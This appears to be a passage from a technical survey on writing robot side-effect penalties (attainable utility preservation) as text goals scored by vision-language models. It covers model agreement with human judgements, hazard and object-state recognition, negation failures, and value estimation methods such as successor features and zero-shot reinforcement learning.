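Psychologists have studied how people group objects using the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. Researchers used 4.7 million such choices about 1,854 objects to derive 66 dimensions that describe how people compare the objects. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study by Changde Du and colleagues that gave the same task to ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. The models' choices also yielded dimensions that people could interpret, such as "animal-related", and these aligned strongly with the human ones.

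Agreement on individual choices is more modest. E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, tested three sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, on more than 450,000 triplets. The models matched the human choice 37 to 41 per cent of the time when they answered immediately, and 52 to 55 per cent when they reasoned step by step first. Guessing would match 33 per cent of the time, and the practical ceiling is about 69 per cent because people disagree among themselves. The models therefore covered only 11 to 23 per cent of the distance from guessing to the ceiling without reasoning, and 54 to 62 per cent with it. A designer who saves time by asking for immediate answers may lose most of the above-chance agreement with people.

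Agreement also depends on how broad the categories are. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) collected separate judgements for broad differences, fine differences within one category, and the boundaries between categories. They then fine-tuned vision models on a large set of judgements simulated by a model that had learned to imitate people.

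| Judgement | Agreement among people | Models before fine-tuning | Models after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 61.9% | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% |
| Fine differences within a category | 65.9% | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% |
| Category boundaries | 89.2% | 70.4–93.7% | Up to 93.2% |

(Models can exceed the agreement among people because Muttenthaler and colleagues scored them against the majority answer.)

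One standard image classifier placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds before fine-tuning, and near other animals afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as, or slightly better than, the stronger vision models that had not yet been fine-tuned, so adding a language model did not remove the weakness. This suggests that "the dog is unharmed" is a safer text goal than "no living thing is harmed", which relies on the broad grouping that models handle worst.

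Some evidence also suggests that different models learn the same concepts. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, broke down the representations of each of 162 models into 50 dimensions and measured how often each dimension recurred in other models. Human raters could find no clear meaning in 78 per cent of the least shared dimensions, but in only 4 per cent of the most shared ones. Models with more shared dimensions also predicted human similarity judgements better. However, the unshared dimensions contributed just as much to the models' own similarity scores for pairs of images. These scores may therefore depend partly on features that no person would recognise.

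Even perfect agreement about similarity would leave out much of what people care about. A wedding ring and a cheap copy are very similar objects, but losing the original is much worse. The 66 human dimensions mostly describe what objects are and how they look. A few, such as "valuable or precious" and "weapon-related", relate more closely to worth or danger.

### Knowing about a danger and seeing it

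A model may correctly state that bleach and ammonia are dangerous together and still fail to detect the two bottles on a shelf. Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) separated these abilities in *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models*, using 1,207 synthetic laboratory images, each paired with a written list of the objects in it, their condition and their positions. All seven models they tested found hazards better with the written list than from the image alone.

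The gap was largest for a small model, LLaVA-NeXT 7B. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed hazards and false alarms, was 0 from images and 0.72 from the lists. When the researchers removed labels such as "flammable" from the lists, it still scored 0.54, so it could identify some dangerous situations without them. Given both the image and the list, its score fell to 0.11. Training two newer models to describe the scene in writing before judging it nearly doubled their scores on images.

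The condition of an object is harder to recognise than the object itself, which is a problem for goals like "the vase is intact". In *Do Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Encode Object States?*, Newman, Wang and colleagues (2024) had CLIP choose among ten descriptions of an image. CLIP chose the right object 92 per cent of the time but the right condition only 61 per cent. Accuracy on condition fell to 41 per cent when the wrong answers included close alternatives, such as "solid chocolate" for a picture of melted chocolate. SigLIP, a later model of the same kind, scored 79 and 57 per cent on a subset of the images. Cropping the picture to the object generally did not help.

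*STATUS Bench* (Ukai, Kurita and Inoue, 2025) uses 404 pairs of video frames that differ in an object's condition, such as a cabinet door that is open in one and closed in the other. GPT-4o, which is now well behind the best models, chose the right description for 64 per cent of the frames, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It answered every question about a pair correctly for only 11 per cent of the pairs.

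In this test, nearly all the errors came from models giving the same answer for both frames, but the probabilities behind those answers still differed. When Ukai and colleagues assigned an answer to whichever frame gave it the higher probability, they got 74 per cent of the pairs right, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This is encouraging for AUP because the penalty subtracts one value from another. A model's constant bias towards "open" would largely cancel out, so its scores can be more useful than its answers.

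A single broad sentence about safety may be a poor goal. *Hazard or Anomaly?* (2026) found that vision-language models often mistake unusual scenes for dangerous ones. A goal such as "the room is safe" might therefore penalize a robot for standing a chair on a table but miss a blocked fire exit that looks ordinary. In *HomeSafeBench* (2025), models that explored simulated homes and reported hazards were especially likely to miss objects that could fall and dangers to children. Narrower goals would at least direct the model to the relevant object.

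### Whether a phrase means what people mean by it

Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025), in *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, compared how language models use words such as "enthusiastic" with what people expect. For each word, they calculated how the model's representation of a neutral request would have to change for the model to produce the text it writes when asked to be, say, enthusiastic. They used these changes to build a thesaurus for the model, classing words as synonyms if the changes were similar and as dissimilar if the changes were very different.

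Annotators then judged whether asking for one quality should also produce another. Jones and colleagues kept only the pairs on which all three annotators agreed and looked for clashes with the model's thesaurus. Some requests brought in a quality that people did not expect, and others weakened one that they did expect, as when asking for a "thorough" text makes it less detailed.

To check the clashes, the researchers had the models edit answers to ethical questions and write short pieces such as blog posts. GPT-4 then compared each result with a version produced without the word being tested. Asking Llama 3 8B for an enthusiastic piece made the writing more dishonest 97 per cent of the time. One article about the James Webb Space Telescope announced the discovery of water vapour on Mars. When Mistral 7B edited its answers, making them "witty" also made them more harassing 78 per cent of the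 time, and making them support the "value of freedom" made them more manipulative 85 per cent of the time.

The table gives the average rate at which the predicted failure occurred. The comparison figures come from pairs chosen using only the human judgements.

| Task and model | Unexpected quality: clashes | Unexpected quality: comparison | Expected quality weakened: clashes | Expected quality weakened: comparison |
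|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing, Mistral 7B | 71.0% | 44.0% | 30.4% | 10.9% |
| Editing, Llama 3 8B | 85.6% | 43.2% | 61.5% | 14.1% |
| Writing, Mistral 7B | 66.5% | 36.6% | 29.8% | 6.6% |
| Writing, Llama 3 8B | 79.7% | 48.1% | 28.0% | 12.2% |

The method deliberately searched for bad pairs, so these rates don't measure how often the models misunderstand words in general. The comparison rates for unexpected qualities are also less alarming than they look, because GPT-4 had to say which of two texts was, for example, more dishonest, and random differences alone would produce rates approaching 50 per cent. Both models are small and old by current standards, and the experiment tested how words change a model's writing, not how a model scores a scene.

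Still, designers could adapt the method to text goals. They could score a few thousand varied scenes against every sentence on the list and calculate which scores rise and fall together. People would then say which of these links they expected. If "the residents are comfortable" scored highest when the room was empty and tidy, designers would notice the unexpected link before using the sentence in a penalty. Judging pairs of sentences would be much less work for people than labelling thousands of scenes.

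Explaining a concept more fully does not always help. E and colleagues identified which of the 66 dimensions best explained each human odd-one-out choice, then told the smallest Qwen3-VL model to reason using that dimension. Its agreement with people fell from 53.4 to 49.0 per cent. Training it on written explanations based on the same dimensions raised agreement to 56.8 per cent. The model could learn the human criterion from examples but could not reliably apply it from a description.

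What people mean also changes with context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which people see a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart next to a picture of a deer, and pick the canoe as the odd one out. A model that ignores the deer picks the dog, because the other two are vehicles. Letting the context change how the model compared the images improved its accuracy by up to 15 per cent. A text goal usually has one fixed embedding, so "the glass is intact" is represented the same way beside a dinner table and beside a recycling bin. Designers can write the context into the goal, but only for situations they foresee.

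### Counting independent goals

Even if every sentence on a list works as intended, the list may contain fewer distinct goals than sentences. Text embeddings often lie in a narrow cone and share a large common component, so even unrelated sentences have high similarity scores. Sentences about the same object are closer still. Newman and colleagues found that CLIP's text embeddings cluster by object rather than by condition, so "whole apple" and "sliced apple" are near neighbours.

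Take four sentences: "the vase is intact", "the vase has no cracks", "the carpet is clean" and "the cat is unharmed". Suppose the two vase sentences have a similarity of 0.95 and every other pair has a similarity of 0.80. In that order, the similarity matrix is

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.95 & 0.80 & 0.80\\ 0.95 & 1 & 0.80 & 0.80\\ 0.80 & 0.80 & 1 & 0.80\\ 0.80 & 0.80 & 0.80 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

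For $n$ sentences, a common way to count the independent directions is

$$N = \frac{n^2}{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}.$$

This gives $n$ when all the embeddings are at right angles and 1 when they are identical. Here the squared entries add up to 12.205, so $N = 16/12.205$, or about 1.3, and by this measure the four sentences provide little more than one direction.

That count is often too pessimistic for AUP. If all the scenes match the common part of the sentences about equally well, it adds the same amount to every score and cancels in the averaged form of AUP. To remove it from the count as well, subtract the average of the four embeddings from each one. In terms of the matrix, each entry becomes

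$$C_{ij} = K_{ij} - r_i - r_j + m,$$

where $r_i$ is the average of row $i$ and $m$ is the average of the whole matrix. The new vectors no longer have length 1, so the count becomes the square of the sum of the diagonal entries, divided by the sum of all squared entries. The diagonal adds up to 0.525 and the squares to about 0.118, which gives $0.525^2/0.118$, or about 2.3.

After this subtraction, four sentences can provide at most 3, and they would reach 3 if the vase sentences were no more alike than the others. The second vase sentence therefore adds little, while the carpet and cat sentences each add something new. For a list of opposite pairs, such as "an intact vase" and "a broken vase", designers could instead subtract one embedding from the other in each pair and compare the resulting differences, which also removes much of what the embeddings share.

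Counting directions among embeddings takes little compute, but it is only a first check because the penalty depends on changes in attainable utility. Two goals with very different embeddings may have attainable utilities that always change together, as when both goals require the robot to stay switched on. Conversely, a goal that rewards painting both the fence and the shed adds no new direction to those of the two separate goals, yet spilling one of two tins of paint affects only the combined goal, because the remaining tin is enough for either job but not both. A better check would record how a sample of actions changes the attainable utility of each goal, then count the independent directions in that table.

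Having many goal descriptions does not show that they cover the range of what people care about. A thousand sentences about furniture could differ widely from one another without mentioning privacy, and averaging over them would also dilute the penalty for each harm.

### Who writes the list

A robot's designer knows what it can do but not which objects have sentimental value to the household, such as a grandmother's mug. The residents know this, but they may not think to mention ordinary things that nobody has ever damaged, such as the seal on the fridge door. A language model can generate hundreds of plausible concerns in minutes, but it has no information about the particular household.

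Builders of safety benchmarks face a similar problem. For *HomeSafe-Bench*, a set of 438 videos of household dangers, Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to survey the ways a robot could cause harm at home. They added injury reports from about 100 US hospitals to cover rare risks that synthetic data often misses. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) also bases its scenarios on real injury reports. Such reports help identify dangers a model has missed, but they don't cover harms without injury, such as a lost photograph or a robot reading someone's letters, so they leave out much of what a side-effect penalty should protect.

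*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) studies rules for robots written by people and by models. Automatic revision made both kinds agree better with the desired answers on a safety benchmark, and it tended to make the rules more general. General rules suit a language model that reasons about a planned action, but they work less well as text goals, because a camera image may show whether the knives are in their drawer but rarely whether "nobody's interests have suffered".

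A sensible approach would be to have a language model draft many specific sentences, use injury reports to add dangers it missed, and let residents add and remove items. Residents' additions matter most for sentimental value and local custom. Visitors, neighbours and small children are also affected but are unlikely to edit the list, so someone would have to represent them.

Cultural bias can enter through the list, the scoring model or the data used to check them, but there is little evidence about this. Freire and colleagues warn that ETHICS relies mainly on English-speaking crowdworkers with a US-centred view, and its instructions asked for the perspective of a typical American. An accuracy of 74 per cent therefore measures agreement with one population, and the study did not test whether agreement is lower with others. The hospital reports in *HomeSafe-Bench* are also American, so they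 reflect the homes, appliances and habits of one country.

Listing both a sentence and its opposite avoids cultural disagreements about which outcome is better, but not disagreements about which differences matter. In a kosher kitchen, putting a pan used for meat among the dishes used for dairy is a harm, but a list that only includes "the pans are clean and put away" would not register it. To find such gaps, designers could show residents recordings of a robot at work, ask what they mind, and count how many complaints match a sentence on the list.

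## Estimating how attainable a text goal is

A similarity score measures how well a single moment matches the text, whereas attainable utility depends on what the agent could bring about later. Two pictures of a vase may score equally well even if one vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt. Methods meant to estimate attainable utility from these scores differ in how much experience they need for each new text goal, and some of them estimate a different quantity.

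### A separate network for each goal

The most direct method is to train one Q-network per goal, as Turner and colleagues did in SafeLife, using a million steps for each network. At that rate, a list of 30 sentences, each describing a goal, would need 30 million steps, six times as many as a whole SafeLife run usually took.

Much of this cost comes from the learning algorithm. PPO learns from the actions of the policy it is currently training, so each goal needs an agent that spends a million steps pursuing it. In the grid worlds of *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues used Q-learning, which can update every goal from the same step. When the agent takes an action and arrives in state $s'$, the estimate for goal $i$ moves towards

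$$R_i(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(s',a').$$

The maximum uses the best next action for goal $i$, whatever the agent actually does next. An agent that crosses a room to fetch a cup can therefore learn about vases, carpets and doors on the way. This is called off-policy learning, and in their SafeLife paper, Turner and colleagues suggest using it to train the auxiliary values alongside the main task. They also suggest learning only the difference in value between each action and the no-op, which is all that the averaged form of AUP uses.

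Text goals suit off-policy learning because a pretrained encoder can score stored images against a new sentence. But the stored experience must include the relevant events, and training 30 networks still takes about 30 times as much computation as training one.

The discount factor also affects the penalty. In the crate level, AUP worked best with a discount factor of about 0.996. At lower settings, each goal's Q-value depended mostly on the agent's immediate surroundings, so ordinary movement incurred a large penalty. Settings closer to 1 made the Q-values harder to learn from the same amount of experience.

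### One network for all sentences

A single network can take the goal as an extra input and estimate $Q(s,a,g)$, where $g$ is the sentence's embedding. Schaul and colleagues introduced such universal value functions in 2015. Each stored step can then help train the network on many sentences, and the network can estimate values for sentences outside its training data.

In *Steering Your Generalists*, Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues (2024) trained a network of this kind for robot arms. It takes a camera image, a possible action and an instruction such as "put pepper in pot". They trained it on two collections of recordings, with about 45,000 and 130,000 episodes, and treated the last three steps of each episode as success. When the robot is running, an existing policy proposes several actions, and the network's values determine which one the robot takes. This improved performance on real robots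 by 82 per cent.

The network only had to rank actions for the instruction the robot was following, but AUP also depends on how much two values differ for goals the robot is not following. Opposite sentences make this harder, because "the vase is intact" and "the vase is broken" have very similar embeddings but should have very different values once the vase breaks. Using the difference between the two embeddings as the input would make the contrast easier to learn.

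### Values as dot products

For plain similarity scores, the method in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) can value every sentence without giving the network any sentences. The method separates predictions about the future from the rewards attached to that future.

Let $x(s)$ be the embedding of the camera image in state $s$, rescaled to length 1. The reward for a sentence with embedding $g$ is then $x(s)\cdot g$. Suppose the agent follows a fixed policy $\pi$, a rule that determines its action in every state. Its expected total reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

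$$Q^\pi_g(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,x(s_t)\cdot g\Big]=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,x(s_t)\Big]\cdot g=\psi^\pi(s,a)\cdot g.$$

The sentence can move outside the sum because it is the same at every step. What remains is $\psi^\pi(s,a)$, the discounted total of the image embeddings that the agent can expect. Barreto and colleagues call the entries of this vector successor features. They follow the same kind of recursion as a Q-value, with the embedding in place of the reward:

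$$\psi^\pi(s,a)=x(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\psi^\pi(s',\pi(s'))\big].$$

Standard reinforcement learning methods can therefore learn $\psi$, although the network has to output hundreds of numbers instead of one.

In the two-number example, the pictures of the whole vase and the broken vase have the rescaled embeddings (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0). If the policy is to stand still and the discount factor is 0.99, $\psi$ is (60, 80) for the no-op and (99.6, 0.8) for breaking the vase. The dot products with "an intact vase", (0.8, 0.6), are 96 and 80.16, the same Q-values as before. With "a broken vase", (1, 0), they are 60 and 99.6. Evaluating another sentence requires one more dot product per action but no new experience.

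The derivation works only if the reward is a weighted sum of the embedding's entries. The difference between two sentences' scores qualifies, since $x\cdot g - x\cdot b = x\cdot(g-b)$. Goal-baseline regularization, the correction by Rocamonde and colleagues that moves the image embedding towards a line between two sentences, does not. If $v$ is the embedding after this move, their reward expands to

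$$R(s)=1-\tfrac12\lVert v-g\rVert^2=\tfrac12+v\cdot g-\tfrac12\lVert v\rVert^2.$$

Without regularization, $v$ is the original image embedding. Its length is always 1, so the constants in the reward cancel and only $v\cdot g$ is left. With any regularization, the length of $v$ varies from image to image, and the reward contains squares of the embedding's entries. Successor features record totals of the entries, which do not determine the totals of their squares. For example, a quantity that is 0 half the time and 1 the other half has the same average as one that is always 0.5, but their squares average 0.5 and 0.25. Designers could add every product of two entries as a feature, but an embedding with 768 numbers has 295,296 such products.

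The share $p$, which compares a sentence with its opposite, is not a weighted sum either. For a fixed list of goals, designers can make each goal's $p$ a separate feature, so $\psi$ has one entry per goal. Barreto and colleagues point out that any reward can fit the scheme this way. However, adding a new sentence then requires new training.

### A crate that can be moved back

These values describe an agent that stands still forever, whereas attainable utility measures what the agent could achieve if it tried. The difference matters most for changes the agent can undo.

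Suppose a crate is in its usual place, and the goal "the crate is in its place" gives a reward of 1 at each step while it stays there and 0 otherwise. If the agent pushes the crate one square away and could return it by the sixth step, an agent pursuing the goal would lose the rewards for steps one to five, which add up to 4.9 after discounting. If the agent instead wedges the crate in a corner, where it can't be retrieved, the loss is 99.

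If the agent's later policy is to stand still, the crate never comes back after either push, so both pushes have a penalty of 99. The penalty then measures how much the scene changes, as described by the sentences, regardless of whether the agent can reverse the change. Putting the crate back also changes the scene, so it incurs a second penalty of 99. The round trip has a total penalty of 198, compared with about 9.7 when AUP uses the best attainable values.

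| Action | Penalty using the best attainable values | Penalty if the later policy is to stand still |
|---|---|---|
| Push the crate one square, with a way to return it | 4.9 | 99 |
| Wedge the crate in a corner | 99 | 99 |
| Put a vase on a belt that drops it by the sixth step | 0 | 94.1 |

The last row shows that the simpler calculation has an advantage, because it includes delayed damage that the best attainable values leave out as long as the agent could still rescue the vase. Designers could therefore use both, with the standing-still values as a check.

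Fixed-policy values also cause a problem when the goals include both a sentence and its opposite, because the penalty no longer depends mainly on which condition the agent cannot restore. In the toy example, breaking the vase changes the best attainable value of "a broken vase" by only 0.4, since an agent that hasn't broken the vase could still do so one step later. When the value is computed for an agent that stands still, the change is 39.6.

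Values estimated from other fixed policies can understate damage. Suppose they come from recordings of a clumsy robot that has a 5 per cent chance of breaking the vase at each step. The robot would probably break the vase before long anyway, so breaking it now lowers the estimated value of "the vase is intact" by only 16.6 instead of 99.

Designers who borrow a value function from robotics should therefore check whether it estimates what the robot achieved in the recorded data or what it could achieve. Memmel and colleagues, whose method has a model describe a video before judging it, calculated returns directly from recorded attempts when they trained a robot offline. *OVOGO* (2026) trains its value function from robot logs without explicitly maximizing over actions that the robot never took. Both choices help keep learning stable, but values close to the recorded behaviour may underestimate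 what the robot could do. Nakamoto and colleagues chose an algorithm designed to estimate the best value the data can support, which is closer to what AUP needs.

### Taking the best of several policies

Attainable utility requires a different policy for each sentence:

$$Q^*_g(s,a)=\max_\pi\;\psi^\pi(s,a)\cdot g.$$

One vector cannot replace this maximum, because the best policy depends on the goal. The best policy leaves the vase alone for "an intact vase" and smashes it for "a broken vase", so the two goals lead to different future images and different totals.

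Barreto and colleagues keep a library of policies, each with its own $\psi$. For a new goal, they calculate the dot product for every policy and use the highest. In the crate example, a library whose only policy is to stand still gives a penalty of 99 for the first push. Adding a policy that returns the crate lowers this to 4.9.

They also prove a bound on how much the agent can lose by relying on the library. If the values are exact and the image embeddings have length 1, the loss is at most

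$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\min_j\lVert g-g_j\rVert,$$

where each $g_j$ is a goal whose best policy is in the library. This guarantee is weak for text embeddings. Two sentences with a similarity score of 0.95 are about 0.32 apart, which gives a bound of 63 at a discount factor of 0.99. Breaking the vase in the toy example changes the value of "an intact vase" by only 15.84. The real loss may be far below the bound, but designers would have to measure it.

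### Policies for any reward

Zero-shot reinforcement learning replaces the library with one network that covers a continuous range of policies. A vector $z$ selects the policy:

$$\pi_z(s)=\arg\max_a\,\psi(s,a,z)\cdot z.$$

For a sentence scored by plain similarity, $z$ can be the sentence's embedding $g$, and the estimated attainable utility is $\psi(s,a,g)\cdot g$. The $g$ inside $\psi$ selects a policy suited to the sentence, and the $g$ outside it scores the images that the policy leads to.

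Touati, Rapin and Ollivier compared 11 methods of this kind on 13 simulated tasks in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022). The best, forward-backward representations, averaged 81 per cent of the score of agents trained separately on each task's reward with the same data. This method learns its own features instead of using an image encoder's. One network, $F(s,a,z)$, summarizes where the agent will go under policy $\pi_z$, and another, $B(s')$, summarizes how it can reach state $s'$. Together they estimate how often the agent will visit each state. To find $z$ for a new reward, the method averages $r(s)B(s)$ over stored states. Designers could therefore use $p$ or a regularized score as the reward.

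The resulting policies are exactly optimal only for rewards that are weighted sums of the features. In one test, the agent had to reach chosen points in a maze. It couldn't learn the task with its two coordinates as features, even though they described its position perfectly, because a weighted sum of them can only reward going as far as possible in some direction, not stopping at a point in the middle. An encoder that describes a room well may likewise provide poor features for planning. CLIP's image embeddings avoid this problem for plain similarity rewards, but the network has to learn about hundreds of features, many of which may have nothing to do with the goals.

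Adding features can make performance worse. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of features in a maze task. With the usual method of finding $z$, which fits the reward by least squares, success fell from 74.3 per cent with 50 features to 9.2 per cent with 500. Least squares gives every stored state equal weight, so it can neglect rare ones. If only 1 per cent of a robot's images show a broken vase, a fit that scores every vase as intact has a mean squared error of 0.01 but is useless for a side-effect penalty.

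Tu and colleagues improve the fit by widening the gap between high-reward and low-reward states. Their method kept success at about 80 per cent with 500 features. On nine simulated tasks, it raised average success across five sets of features from 28.7 to 35.1 per cent. Handling objects remained difficult, especially more than one. Success rose from 38.9 to 44.7 per cent with one cube, but only from 2.2 to 7.3 per cent with two. Household goals often involve several objects, so zero-shot values are probably not yet accurate enough for a long list of such goals.

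*RLZero* (Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) computes $z$ from a sentence in another way. A video model generates a short clip of what the sentence describes. An image encoder then finds the most similar frames in the agent's past experience, and $z$ is the average of those frames' features. This takes about 25 seconds per sentence, so a list of 30 would take less than 15 minutes. The closest competing method needed three to five hours of training per sentence.

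Sikchi and colleagues tested 25 instructions, such as "cartwheel" and "lie down", and had GPT-4o compare each method's behaviour with that of a baseline agent trained on image-text similarity. Their method won 83.2 per cent of the comparisons, and a stronger training algorithm with the same kind of reward as the baseline won 51.2 per cent. Generating the clip seems to be worth the time, because mapping a language embedding directly to $z$ lowered the win rate for one simulated robot from 91.4 to 65.7 per cent. However, all the instructions concerned the robot's own body, and the image search sometimes matched the background instead of the robot. It could easily miss a vase in the corner of a room in the same way.

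### Goals the agent cannot pursue

These estimates all depend on what the agent has learned to do. Suppose the goal is "the fence is painted", painting takes 50 steps, and the agent is about to spill the only tin of paint. For an agent that can paint, the goal is worth $100 \times 0.99^{50}$, or 60.5, and spilling the paint reduces that value to zero. An agent that has never learned to paint estimates the value as zero with or without the paint, so it receives no penalty for the spill. An agent that succeeds 7.3 per cent of the time, the success rate in the two-cube task, receives a penalty of 4.4, which is less than the penalty for pushing the crate one square.

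Goals that are already met, such as "the vase is intact", are less vulnerable because the agent can achieve them by doing nothing. For these goals, lack of skill tends to cause the opposite error. An agent that has not learned to put a crate back will treat every displaced crate as lost, so the penalty will discourage harmless movements. Adding policies or training the agent longer can therefore raise the penalty for some actions and lower it for others.

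The humanoid robot trained by Rocamonde and colleagues never learned to stand on one leg. If "a humanoid robot standing on one leg" were an auxiliary goal, damage to a leg might hardly change the goal's estimated value.

A low estimate does not always mean that the robot is incapable. In *Latent Jacobian Steer*, Swaminathan, Sood and colleagues (2026) used a zero-shot controller for a humanoid robot whose policy receives only measurements of the robot's own body and its recent actions, and whose training did not involve handling objects. By searching for commands in a simulator, they got the unchanged controller to lift a shutter and walk through the opening, and to open a door while carrying a cube. The controller could already produce the necessary movements, but a value estimate limited to the same inputs could not have detected a jammed door.

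Recorded data also limits these estimates. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other physical systems, notes that no method of learning from logs can provide evidence about outcomes missing from them, and that larger value models do not remove this limit. A careful household robot's logs will contain few broken vases. Some methods deliberately lower the values of actions absent from the data. With these methods, AUP may penalize a harmless action because it is unfamiliar. Simulated accidents could supply some of the missing examples.

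Designers can test for these problems before relying on a goal. In a simulator, they can have the agent pursue the goal each sentence describes and record how often it succeeds. They can then cause the harm that the goal is supposed to cover and check whether its estimated value falls. If it doesn't, the goal doesn't help cover that harm, even if the reward model scores every image correctly. Designers should drop such a goal because it only dilutes the averaged penalty.

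## What recognition errors do to the penalty

The effect of a recognition error on AUP depends on how much the error changes the difference between two attainable utilities. An error can leave that difference almost unchanged or remove nearly all of it. Benchmarks for vision-language models usually don't measure this change, because they count how often a model picks the right description.

In the vase example, only two scores matter. Let $u$ be the score for "the vase is intact" while the vase is whole, and $v$ the score after it breaks. With a discount factor of 0.99, the gap in Q-values between doing nothing and breaking the vase is

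$$\big|Q(\text{break})-Q(\varnothing)\big|=\begin{cases}99\,(u-v) & \text{if } u\ge v,\\ 0.99\,(v-u) & \text{if } v>u.\end{cases}$$

The two cases differ by a factor of 100, because an agent pursuing a broken vase loses only one step by waiting.

### Reversed and ignored negations

Suppose the model confuses "intact" with "broken", so that $u$ is 0 and $v$ is 1. The gap falls from 99 to 0.99, because a broken vase was always easy to obtain.

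Taking the absolute value in the penalty doesn't fix this, because attainable utility assumes the best behaviour for each goal. The best behaviour for the reversed goal is to smash the vase, so the difference is only 0.99, and ignoring its sign cannot make it larger. The absolute value would work if the agent's later behaviour were fixed. For an agent that stands still forever, for example, the gap is $99\,|u-v|$ whichever way round the scores are. Designers who also compute standing-still values, as a check on delayed damage, would therefore catch reversed sentences too.

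Listing both "the vase is intact" and "the vase is broken" also protects against the model swapping the two, because each sentence then gets the score the other should have. Listing both doesn't help if the model gives a sentence and its negation almost the same score, which is a common failure.

Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) found in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* that CLIP-like models treat "a dog" and "no dog" as nearly the same. In their test, NegBench, a model chooses among four captions for an image. On one set of photographs, CLIP was right 82 per cent of the time when the correct caption described what was present, but only 3 per cent when it described what was absent. Guessing would give 25 per cent. Versions of CLIP with up to seven times as many parameters did no better.

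The likely cause is the training data, since people rarely caption a picture with what it doesn't show. *Not Just What's There* (2026) reports that at most 0.7 per cent of captions contain a negation, and *Know "No" Better* (2025) reports that many of those don't match their images. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) add in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* that a training batch rarely contains both "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass". A model can therefore do well in training by matching the main words and ignoring the rest.

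If a designer writes the goal as "the vase is not broken", such a model scores it like "the vase is broken", and the gap is at most 0.99. Converting the two sentences into the share $p$ makes the problem worse, because the model scores both sentences equally on every picture, so $p$ is always one half and the penalty is zero.

Affirmative words such as "whole" and "intact" avoid the word "not", but the model still has to recognize the conditions they describe. Newman and colleagues found that CLIP identified an object's condition among close alternatives only 41 per cent of the time. Some of those alternatives contained negations, such as "chocolate that is not melted". All the changes in their dataset were irreversible, like slicing an apple, and AUP should penalize irreversible changes most.

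Newer embedding models have improved less at negation than their general performance suggests. According to *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL-Embedding model ranked first on a major leaderboard for multimodal embeddings in January 2026. In *CORE* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026), it scored 39 per cent on the four-way negation test, compared with 27 per cent for SigLIP 2 and 74 per cent for the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B, which processes the image and text together.

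Processing images and text together is not enough for a model to handle negation. A reranker, which sorts search results by examining each image alongside the query, scored only 26 per cent, even though it is based on the same Qwen3-VL family. Song and colleagues conclude that ordinary reranker training erodes sensitivity to negation. Training the reranker on their data raised its score to 70 per cent. The embedding model they trained to imitate a reranker reached 50 per cent.

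CLIP's text encoder represents negation internally. Sammani and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the encoder's intermediate activity, and it distinguished captions from their negations at least 99 per cent of the time. But this information has little effect on the final similarity score. When they shifted the encoder's activity in the direction associated with negation, the top search result was correct 54 per cent of the time, up from 45 per cent.

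Designers can also recover some of the information by subtraction. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) subtracts the embedding of "X" from that of "not X" and compares the result with images. In a random pair of images, one with X and one without, the image without X scores higher about 70 per cent of the time. That is better than guessing, but still weak for a penalty that may depend on a single object.

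Fine-tuning on negated captions can help too. Alhamoud and colleagues used it to improve recall on negated searches by 10 per cent. But an earlier fine-tuned model, ConCLIP, placed all negated captions at the same point in its embedding space, so "no water on the floor" and "no cat on the stove" would be the same goal.

Rewards that compare captions with goals can be reversed, so that a violated goal scores higher than a satisfied one. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) gives an example in which a text encoder assigns a similarity of 0.82 to two paraphrases and 0.94 to a sentence and its negation. Suppose a captioner correctly writes "the vase is undamaged" before the accident and "the vase is not intact" afterwards, and the scores against "the vase is intact" follow the same pattern. Then $u$ is 0.82 and $v$ is 0.94, a gap of only 0.12. With a threshold of 0.9, the agent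 would earn nothing for the whole vase and 0.94 for the broken one.

*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) tries to correct such encoders by fine-tuning them on contrasting sentences that a language model generated. A simpler option is to skip the text encoder and ask a language model whether the caption means the vase is intact.

### Attributes, word order and position

A model that matches the main words can also fail to link each word to the right object. Suppose a household has a red vase and a blue one, and the goal is "the red vase is whole". If the score depends only on whether the picture contains something red, a vase and something whole, it won't change when the robot smashes the red vase, because the pieces are still red and the blue vase is still whole. Since $u$ equals $v$, there is no penalty.

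Song and colleagues tested this kind of error with captions that swap details, such as "a white plate and a black chair" and "a black plate and a white chair". Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B was right 56 per cent of the time on swaps and 79 per cent of the time when the wrong caption added a new object, attribute or relation. Qwen3-VL-8B, which processes both inputs together, scored 73 per cent on swaps and 84 per cent on additions.

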